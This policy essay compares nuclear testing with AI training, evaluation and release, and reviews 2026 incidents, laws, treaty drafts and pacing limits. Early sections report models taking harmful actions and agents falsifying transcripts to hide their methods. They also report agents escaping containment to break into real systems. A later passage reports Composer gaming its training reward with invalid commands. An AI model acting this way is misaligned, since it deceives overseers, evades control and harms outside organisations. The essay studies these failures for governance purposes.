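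Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the accidents revealed. When Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 showed the same kinds of behavior about 30 percent of the time.

The record of an evaluation can also be unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it assessed, METR found that agents had falsified small parts to hide how they had done their tasks. To examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, METR relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

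### Whether these incidents resemble Castle Bravo

The incidents, like the Castle Bravo explosion of 1954, affected outsiders who had no warning and no part in the test. In both cases the testers misjudged how far the effects could reach. Bravo's planners underestimated the yield, and AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

Outsiders had trouble tracing the source of the break-ins. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that it had been broken into, but OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own evaluation until July 20. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed that Anthropic's models had broken in.

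The Hugging Face incident did far less harm than Bravo. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Bravo's fallout also came from the explosion itself, while the harm in 2026 came from what the models did when containment failed. OpenAI's agents had begun to misbehave in training, and a released model with the same tendencies and too few safeguards might misbehave in ordinary use. So the incidents are better evidence that the models were dangerous than that evaluation is a uniquely dangerous stage.

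The response was more like the move to underground testing in 1963 than a comprehensive ban. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, and AISI paused its highest-risk ones. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 AISI was ready to resume most of its work, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Companies kept releasing new models in the meantime. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, during AISI's pause, although the incidents had led it to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". OpenAI's response did affect development, because it delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs and quarantined the prototype's weights.

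### The evaluation against the six features

| Feature of a nuclear test | Does an evaluation have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals whether the design works | Yes, imperfectly | Measurement is its purpose, but a model may behave differently outside the test |
| It is separate from making the weapon | Mostly | It does not change the weights, but developers use the results to guide further training |
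| It is a discrete event | Partly | Each run has a start and an end, but a developer may carry out many thousands |
| Outsiders can detect it | Rarely | The computation looks like ordinary use, unless the model affects outside systems |
| It is not itself fielding | Yes | The developer has not put the model into service, even if the model escapes containment |
| It can do harm while it happens | Yes | Agents under test broke into real systems in 2026 |

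Unlike a nuclear test, an evaluation leaves the tested model intact, and the developer can release exact copies of it. The result applies directly to those copies until the developer trains the model further or connects it to new tools.

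## How training, testing and use began to overlap, late 2024 to 2026

In 2023, campaigners for a pause in AI development could picture it as one large training run, followed by testing and then use. Since late 2024, these stages have begun to overlap. Developers now train models differently, use more computation for each answer, build more elaborate software around finished weights, and have models do much of the research.

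### A training step with a test inside it

During pretraining the right answer is already in the data, because the next token is whatever the original author wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt a task before there is anything to learn from. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe such a loop for a model with 8 billion parameters that they trained on mathematics:

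1. The software picks 48 problems, and one group of chips runs the current model 16 times on each, for 768 attempts in all. An attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and a solution of up to 2,048 tokens.
2. A checker scores each attempt.
3. The software subtracts the average score for that problem from the attempt's own score. The difference is the attempt's "advantage."
4. A second group of chips adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
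5. The first group of chips loads the new weights and starts on more problems.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model solves a problem in 4 of its 16 attempts. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

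The researchers also kept 1,000 problems out of training. After every 100 updates, they ran the model 16 times on each of these problems and recorded how often it was right, without changing the weights. The European Commission's counting rules exclude purely diagnostic computation, so they would presumably leave out these tests but include the scoring that changed the model during the same run.

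The pass rate on the held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The best method had a ceiling of 61 percent. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

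This weakens the comparison with the first feature of a nuclear test, that it reveals whether a design works. If a developer can predict the rest of a run from its early part, it learns less by finishing the run. But the curve predicts scores on one kind of mathematics problem, and a developer training a frontier model also wants to know what else the model can do.

Reinforcement learning also makes a training run less of a discrete event, because each update leaves a usable set of weights. The developer can stop at any point, evaluate the model, release it and resume training later.

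Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognize from outside, because the chips that produce the model's attempts run the same kind of software as chips that serve customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring that would begin by finding out whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. In reinforcement learning, many of the chips run an existing model as part of training a new one. For an inspector, telling the two uses apart would be like telling a subcritical experiment from a forbidden hydronuclear test.

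Reinforcement learning has made training runs more like nuclear tests in one respect, because an agent can do harm during the run. It takes actions as it trains, whereas a model in pretraining only predicts text. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from training runs.

### Training on live users

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, has gone furthest in combining training with use. Its coding model, Composer, learns partly from its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It adjusts the weights, runs evaluations to check that the new version isn't worse, and releases it if the results are good.

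This training produced modest gains. In a comparison conducted with live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. The training also produced faults that Cursor had to find while the model was already in use. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

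Training, evaluation and release still happen in order within each cycle. But the cycle repeats several times a day, and each version is trained on data from the use of the previous one. A training run for such a model therefore no longer has the fifth feature of a nuclear test, which is that the test does not itself field the weapon.

### More computation for each answer

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model. Such models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps often produce a better answer. A user can also run the model many times on the same question and choose among the results. OpenAI's announcement gave o1's scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students:

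| Attempts per problem | How the final answer was chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The only answer | 74% |
| 64 | The most common answer | 83% |
| 1,000 | The answer ranked highest by a trained scoring function | 93% |

The weights of o1 were the same in all three cases, although the last also needed the scoring function. Raising the score by 19 percentage points took a thousand times as many attempts.

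More training can also raise scores, but it may cost more than extra inference. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, considers the data on reinforcement learning thin and adds that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls fast. Training costs are also spread over all later uses, while extra inference costs money every time.

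A training run therefore reveals less of what a model can do, because part of its capability depends on how much computation is later used to run it. An evaluation that uses little computation can therefore underestimate a model. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, supports monitoring large training runs but accepts that reasoning models can gain new capabilities without one (Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*). Outsiders would also struggle to detect such gains, since a model using a lot of computation on one problem looks much like a model serving many customers.

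### Scaffolding and teams of agents

Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and a record of earlier work. It can greatly improve performance without changing the model's weights. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University built SWE-agent, which lets a model search files, edit code and run tests. With it, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 12.5 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. The same model fixed 1.3 percent when it was given the relevant files and had to write the fix in one go.

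Developers also run many copies of a model as a team. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was the weak model's own, and the highest was the strong model's after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between these scores in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation. They proposed the hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings with one another, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

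Better scaffolding resembles the longer-range missiles that made existing warheads more useful without a nuclear test. It weakens the case that the training run has the first feature, because completing the run doesn't show what the model will do with tools that nobody has built yet. But scaffolding is not always separate from training. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in a simulation of the software in which it would later work.

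### Models that help build their successors

By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Anthropic's tests of research skill are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it for a faster version that still gives correct results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

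Models have been weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic selected 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models to propose the next step instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's proposal to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. Because the sample included only moments when the human choice was poor, the result doesn't show that the model has better judgment overall.

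OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set priorities and decided which systems to scale up. Amodei nevertheless believes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models help build their successors.

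If so, a growing share of what developers learn comes from many small experiments rather than from record-breaking training runs. Using models for research also makes testing harder to separate from deployment. A company may already be using a model for research before anyone outside has seen it, which is why some proposals would impose a waiting period on such use.

### How companies divide their computation

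The final training run, including pretraining and post-training, accounts for a small part of what AI companies spend on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and found that the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs of released models |
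|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates have wide margins and measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Companies also spend heavily on running models for customers. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. If final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2025, as they did in 2024, they accounted for about 5 percent of its total compute spending.

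The balance between pretraining and post-training varies much more. In an early, well-documented case, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. At the other extreme, Cursor says 85 percent of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Cursor built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The additional training included further pretraining on code.

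In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University describes the choice of where to spend compute as a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. The article reports that for about a year the trade-off had not favored pretraining. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many tasks.

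Companies can also quickly shift computation to other uses when a rule restricts one. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to more secure systems because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI concludes that discussions about slowing AI should consider where restricted computation goes. Under a training cap, companies would probably use their chips for smaller runs, longer post-training and more inference, unless the agreement limited those too.

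### Why a cap on large runs could still bind

All these methods need a base model, and they work better on a better one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models that predicted text better after pretraining also scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more data improved faster as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. It also found that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rises with the total compute budget, which gives some support to the opposing view.

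Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they do not write out their reasoning. He also calls OpenAI's large training runs "experiments" in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) and says that the results sometimes surprise the company. Large runs therefore still have some of the first feature, despite better methods of prediction.

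Cursor's plans suggest that pretraining still matters, and they are perhaps better evidence than anyone's description of the technology. Although the company achieved strong results with another firm's base model, it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its problems with pretraining and can improve its models that way again.

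A large training run is still "a reasonably visible industrial event," as Daley puts it, because it needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is complete. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that a company with one million could do dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at once. A run of the size that the 2023 letter wanted to pause no longer stands out at such a company.

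*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times its proposed limit of 10^24. If reinforcement learning took the same 3.75 percent of pretraining compute as it did for R1-Zero, it accounted for roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the limit. The limit would have prevented DeepSeek from making the base model, but a company that already had the base model could still have done the reinforcement learning, unless the rule counted the two phases together or capped post-training separately.

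A cap would therefore restrict new base models much more than improvements to old ones. Companies that already had strong base models would keep an advantage, though others could share in it by using open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5.

### Evidence that would decide between the two views

The most direct evidence would come from a developer that kept one base model for several years while increasing post-training, inference and scaffolding. If capabilities leveled off, as the pass rate did in the mathematics experiments, a cap on pretraining would eventually stop most progress. If they kept rising at the recent pace, the cap would not limit the main source of improvement. OpenAI's 18 months with the GPT-4o base come closest to this experiment. They show that progress can continue for that long, but OpenAI returned to pretraining before it was clear whether progress would level off.

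It would also help to know how often discoveries from small experiments work in large models. The method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those the company sells. If that is typical, developers still need large runs to find out which ideas work, which a cap would prevent. If automated research produces methods that transfer reliably, developers could use them to improve models a great deal without exceeding the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* addresses this problem by proposing limits on algorithms research as well as on the size of runs.

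OpenAI's figures on reassigned chips show where the computation went but not how much progress it produced there. Comparing capability gains before and after such a restriction would be more useful than the chip counts alone.

### The nuclear comparison

American weapons laboratories also found ways to substitute simulations and subcritical experiments for nuclear tests, as part of stockpile stewardship. AI developers use the early part of a training run to predict the rest, and small experiments to choose what to try at full size. In both fields, the substitutes work best for things similar to what people have already tried.

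The weapons laboratories made the change because full tests had ended. AI companies were under no cap and made theirs because post-training and inference had become good investments. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better scaffolding also make an existing model more capable, while running a simulation does not make a warhead more powerful. A state that stopped testing kept roughly the weapons it had, apart from modest modifications, but a company that stopped pretraining in 2024 could have had a much stronger model by 2026.

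## First use and release as the test, 2025 to 2026

The equivalent of a nuclear test might be the moment when a finished model first does real work. This happens first inside the company that built the model and again at release.

### The case for release

Customers give a model tasks that no evaluator thought of, and some customers intend harm. Evaluations can miss much of this, so developers learn a good deal about whether a model works only after they release it.

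Rivals learn from a release too, much as other governments learned from India's test in 1974. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Francis (2026) reports in Palladium Magazine that K3 performed about as well on benchmarks as Anthropic's Fable model and that its release shook the AI industry. The release was public evidence of how close a Chinese company had come to the American leaders.

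But Moonshot also gave away K3's weights, so its rivals received the model as well as the news that it worked. The Americans who collected debris from the 1949 Soviet test learned that the Soviet Union had a bomb but did not get a copy of it.

The incentives differ as well. AI Frontiers points out that companies profit from releasing their models widely. Without release, a company loses most of the income it expected from the model, whereas a state that gives up nuclear tests loses data and some confidence in its weapons.

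### Whether release has a nuclear counterpart

Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, who work on nuclear policy, reject the comparison. In a 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, they wrote that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a capability that anyone can use, that people can improve, and that might transform society. Gibbons (2026) quotes their argument in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* when discussing who decides to release a model.

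A nuclear test is a poor match for the release of an AI model, since a test gives no one a weapon to use. Deploying a weapon is closer, but a state that deploys a warhead keeps it under guard and lets only its own forces handle it. A company that releases a model gives access to strangers, who adapt it to their own purposes.

Parts of a release have rough nuclear counterparts. Publishing a model's weights resembles giving weapons to other countries, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to do. A closed release is more like a utility selling electricity while keeping the reactor. LaRoche and Panda still see some use in nuclear history. In a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they discuss lessons for AI from non-proliferation, non-use and verification, and argue that countries should learn to govern AI at home before attempting international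 frameworks.

Gibbons compares release with the use of a weapon. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons also notes that missiles can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while the harm from a released model comes later, when people use it maliciously and at scale.

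That delay makes release more like fielding a weapon than like attacking with one, since somebody usually still has to misuse the model before anyone is hurt. AI agents are a partial exception, because they can cause damage that no user asked for. If release is like fielding, a ban on release is more like the Seabed Treaty, which restricts where states may put nuclear weapons, than like a test ban.

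### Government access before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security." It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models early. The law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether to allow up to 30 days for this examination when they schedule a release.

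The framework applies to models with advanced hacking abilities, regardless of how much computation went into them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which ones qualify as "covered frontier models." The government's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners," a selected group with early access, so the public may wait longer.

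In nuclear terms, the framework adds an inspection between building the weapon and fielding it. It doesn't apply to training or require developers to wait for approval. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as stating that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing" requirement. The legal commentary site Just Security argues that the president would have had to cite an existing statute or get a new law from Congress to create one lawfully.

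### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went much further. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that the department cited national security concerns but did not define them. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Although Commerce's order concerned foreigners, Anthropic had to take both models off the market, according to Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The models returned on July 1.

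OpenAI came under similar pressure. On June 26 it confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as the best way to reach a wider release but did not want it to become "the long-term default."

The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result voluntary in name only. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government acted arbitrarily and only after the models had been released. It also suspects that the government was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military uses of Claude. That motive is hard to prove or rule out while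 the government keeps its reasons secret. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

The withdrawal shows that a closed release, unlike a nuclear explosion, can be partly reversed. Anthropic had kept the weights, so it could stop serving the models and start again 19 days later. The Commerce Department couldn't undo whatever users had already learned or done with the models. It also couldn't have recalled the open-weight Kimi K3, which Moonshot released about a week after Fable returned.

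### What triggers duties under state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes duties at several stages of development. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP or begins a run intended to exceed that figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the company also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

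A frontier developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model on or before the day it releases the model to outsiders. Giving the model to an outside evaluator does not count as release.

SB 53 regulates internal use more lightly. Large developers must periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The summaries are not public. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, whether or not they have released the model involved.

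New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold for large developers as California's law and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state law caps the size of a training run, nor does the EU's AI Act. Of the three, California's law requires the most public information at release.

### Danger before release

In January 2025 METR argued against relying on tests just before release, in a post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Someone could steal an unreleased model's weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue unintended aims while working inside the company. A final check before release would come too late to prevent any of these. METR wanted developers to assess dangerous capabilities earlier and to be more open about the models they used internally.

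METR's examples involve more than one stage. Useful weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, even if no employee has used them, so the risk of theft is a reason to control or secure training. Misuse by employees and misbehavior by the model are dangers of internal use. They depend on what the company lets people and agents do with the model, so the company can reduce them by restricting access.

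The incidents of 2026 supported METR's general point because they happened during training runs and evaluations, and several involved models not yet released. Policy groups have since asked for more information about what happens inside companies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended in May that the government require companies to disclose serious risks of misuse and misalignment. It singled out internal use because the public may never hear of it (CNAS, 2026). After the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and asked for "greater visibility into internal deployments."

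Dario Amodei now wants the law to apply before release as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, and could also block training or internal use.

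### Anthropic's limits of November 2026

Amodei worries most that models now help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei thinks models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon.

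Under the speed limit he proposes, a company that develops a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

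If a company finished a better model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would leave each model 46 days to work on its successors before the next one arrived. A 60-day wait would keep the newest model out of the research until its successor was ready, so the research would always depend on a model one generation old. A 90-day wait would put the research one or two generations behind. In each case, the company could still use older models, and people could continue their own research.

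The rule is hard to apply. Post-training has no natural end, so someone has to decide when the 14 days begin. Someone must also decide which work is "aimed at" capabilities, because a model that repairs shared training software might help both safety and capabilities researchers.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't far enough along. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic has also put off full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones.

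| Measure | Stage it limits | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of June 2026 | Release | Train and use the model internally |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release, after the fact | Keep the weights |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | One kind of internal use | Train, evaluate and release the model, and use it for other work |
| Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | The same kind of internal use, by law | The same |
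| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks | Pretraining of one model | Continue research and post-training |
| Delay of full internal deployment | Internal use | Train the model and use it in a limited way |
| Pause in general release | Release | Train the model and use it internally |

Of these measures, only the pretraining delay limits a large training run, and it has no FLOP threshold. It most resembles the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing, though that pause lasted far longer and involved all three nuclear powers of the time.

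In June, Anthropic had floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American reports that it cited a different nuclear precedent, agreements on intermediate-range missiles, as a loose model. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the production, flight-testing and possession of a class of ground-launched missiles. Anthropic's November measures are far milder and bind only Anthropic.

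### How much time the limits would buy

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much delay each measure would cause. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges. If a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the longer wait promising but too short.

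The pretraining delay had a much smaller effect in Lifland's model. Postponing a run by six weeks while other research continued delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This is some evidence that a company can keep improving its models during a break in large runs. But it is weak evidence about a permanent cap, because a company that waits six weeks still gets its larger base model.

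The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Even if catastrophe were six more generations of Claude away, and all work stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. He takes the difference between the 14 days that Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as evidence that Anthropic will not accept the longer wait alone. The Straits Times links the shorter wait to pressure from investors, who want new models soon.

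Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step" and does not claim they are enough. He rejects a halt because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because he expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He also thinks there is a reason to want more time now that did not exist in 2023. In September he argued that the models of that year were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, while current models offer a great deal to study. He estimates that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

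Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Mowshowitz, who doubts that good management can make superintelligence safe, considers even the high safety standard that Anthropic hopes to set for the industry "woefully inadequate." *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) adds that Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead encourage others to race. The disagreement with Amodei is mainly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, which neither a waiting period nor a nuclear precedent can settle.

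A proposal from June would restrict a model's internal use but not its release. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research, but that everyone else should have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing and no company would gain a dangerous advantage. But the second-ranked company could use the best model to overtake the first, so the frontier might still advance. Howard himself opposes slowing recursive self-improvement, and offered the idea as a challenge to those who say they want to slow it.

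### Release and internal use against the six features

| Feature of a nuclear test | Release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals whether the design works | Mostly. Users find abilities and faults that evaluators missed | Mostly. Staff see how the model handles real work |
| It is separate from making the weapon | Mostly. The weights usually exist already, though some companies train on live users | Partly. The model may help to make its successors |
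| It is a discrete event | Mostly. A release has a date, but companies often widen access in steps | Rarely. Staff may use early versions while training continues |
| Outsiders can detect it | Yes. The developer usually announces it | Barely. Nothing about it need be visible outside |
| It is not itself fielding | No. Release puts the model into service | No, except in small trials. The company puts the model to work for itself |
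| It can do harm while it happens | Yes, though much of the harm comes later, through users | Yes. Employees may misuse the model or agents may escape control |

Release fits most of the features but fails the fifth, because its whole purpose is to put a model into service. It most resembles a first nuclear test in that rivals learn what a developer can do. But the developer may already understand the model's abilities quite well before release, in which case it learns little and simply begins to sell a product.

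First internal use can come closer to a test, at least when a company tries a new model on a few tasks under close watch. Once hundreds of engineers depend on the model every day, the company has deployed it. Outsiders cannot easily tell when the trial ended, because no explosion or product launch marks the change.

Outsiders could not verify Anthropic's 14-day wait from satellite photographs or electricity bills. Anthropic has instead given METR staff roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei calls such access the key to verifying any promise about pace. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators can read internal records and ask staff what a model is doing, but they depend on the company's continued cooperation.

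Governments would find it harder to accept such visitors from a rival state. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because inspections that reassure one side can expose the other's weaknesses. To confirm that a new model was not helping to build its successor, an inspector would have to see what the company's researchers were working on, which is the information rivals most want.

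## What the treaty proposals of 2025 and 2026 would limit

Rival states can check the size of a training run more easily than what a company's researchers do with a finished model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, focuses on training for much the same reason. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. The draft sets its limits in FLOP, though the drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do.

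### The draft's limits on training

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run beforehand, and inspectors approve and monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The drafters aimed the separate limit on post-training at models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Governments cannot stop people from using the many such models whose weights anyone can download, but the drafters think governments can prevent large modifications. The limit would probably have forbidden the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, even though DeepSeek already had the base model.

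A developer whose training run needs approval would give a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. A more lenient version, *Article IV*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that version, a run is automatically approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period.

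The Technical Body could also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through a run. If the partly trained model showed worrying abilities or behavior, the agency could order the developer to pause that run or every run of the same kind. Nuclear test bans have no such provision, because an explosion is over in a fraction of a second. A pause makes sense only if the run slowly builds something that inspectors can examine before it is complete. Pausing would not remove a danger that had already appeared, since the weights would still exist.

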